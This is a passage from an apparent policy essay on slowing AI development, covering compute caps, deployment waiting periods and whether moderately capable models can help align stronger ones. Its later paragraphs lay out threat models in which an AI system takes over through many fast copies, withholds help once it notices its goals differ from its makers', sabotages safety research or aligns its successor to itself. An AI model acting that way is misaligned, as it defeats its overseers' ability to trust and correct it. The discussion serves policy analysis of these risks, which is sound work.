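The complaint that the plan is unworkable has more substance. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, would rather adjust the speed of AI development than pause it, but says nobody yet knows what that would mean in practice. A waiting period for a "much stronger" model requires a way to measure a model's strength, and Nathan Lambert, a guest on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, argues that nobody can measure the frontier.

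Restricting computing power avoids that problem. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their chips, that auditors check the figures, and that the share used to improve capabilities be capped at 15%. The company in their example uses 64% for this. They estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, far more than the waiting period would. But somebody would have to decide which research improves capabilities, and Larsen and Dean admit they can't give a crisp definition. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland would ideally combine the two approaches, because a cap slows research at once and a waiting period has more effect later.

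Judging the danger directly would be even harder. In August the AI Futures Project suggested that outside assessors could hold each company to a risk of, for example, less than 1% a month. If three companies were each at that limit, their combined risk would be about 42% over a year and a half and 66% over three years, so a slower transition would need a stricter monthly limit. By December Lifland preferred caps on computing power for now. Mowshowitz doubts that assessments would restrain an unwilling company, and says that Anthropic already writes one safety framework for California's law and keeps another for its own use.

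Fist and Khan argue in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the United States should build the means to slow down before deciding whether to use them, and start with policies that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. This seems sensible, because most of those means don't exist yet. In September, after Anthropic and OpenAI had each slowed some of their work, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the world needs predictable and verifiable pacing, not ad hoc decisions.

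### Can middling models make stronger ones safe?

A slowdown helps only if people use the time well. Amodei wants companies to spend it on alignment, understanding what happens inside models, and longer testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Many people expect AI to do much of this research. That requires a stage when models are capable enough to help make their successors safe but not yet capable enough to defeat the people supervising them.

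Sceptics doubt that there is such a stage. They think that making a superhuman system safe requires at least the ability of the best human researchers, and that thousands of fast copies of a system with that ability might already be able to take over. Such a system would spend its time studying the goals of AI systems, so it would probably notice if its own goals differed from its makers', and would then have a reason not to help. Even if a safe range of ability exists, it might be narrow, and companies in a race could pass through it before anyone used it.

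Optimists reply that this assumes the system is misaligned to begin with. A model only slightly better than the best human researchers may be much easier to align than one far beyond them, and it wouldn't need perfect values as long as it reliably did the research it was asked to do. Even a misaligned model could do useful work if people limited its access and checked its results. Weaker models could do much of the work of aligning the next ones.

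Much of the disagreement is about what kind of problem alignment is. If it consists of thousands of moderately hard tasks, more labour will solve it, and middling models can provide that labour. But a million competent assistants may all get stuck at the same point if alignment needs a few ideas that only a genius could have.

The evidence so far suggests that middling models can help with work that people can check. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which Amodei presents as typical of what AI is finding across the industry. A programmer can test whether a repair works, and a computer can check the proofs that models now write. But nobody has an equivalent check for whether a model has the right goals. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack, for example, couldn't be sure that the model reading the transcripts for them was honest.

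Models' abilities are uneven, so they may be able to do useful work before they become dangerous overall. In computer security, though, the useful ability is also the dangerous one, because a model that can find 18,000 weaknesses in its maker's systems can presumably find weaknesses in other people's.

The AI Futures Project likes waiting periods partly because they delay when a model could sabotage AI research and align its successor to itself. But a model could also sabotage safety research, where a subtly wrong result may be harder to notice than a broken program. Amodei's rule would keep a new model out of capabilities research for two or three months but let it work on alignment from its first day.
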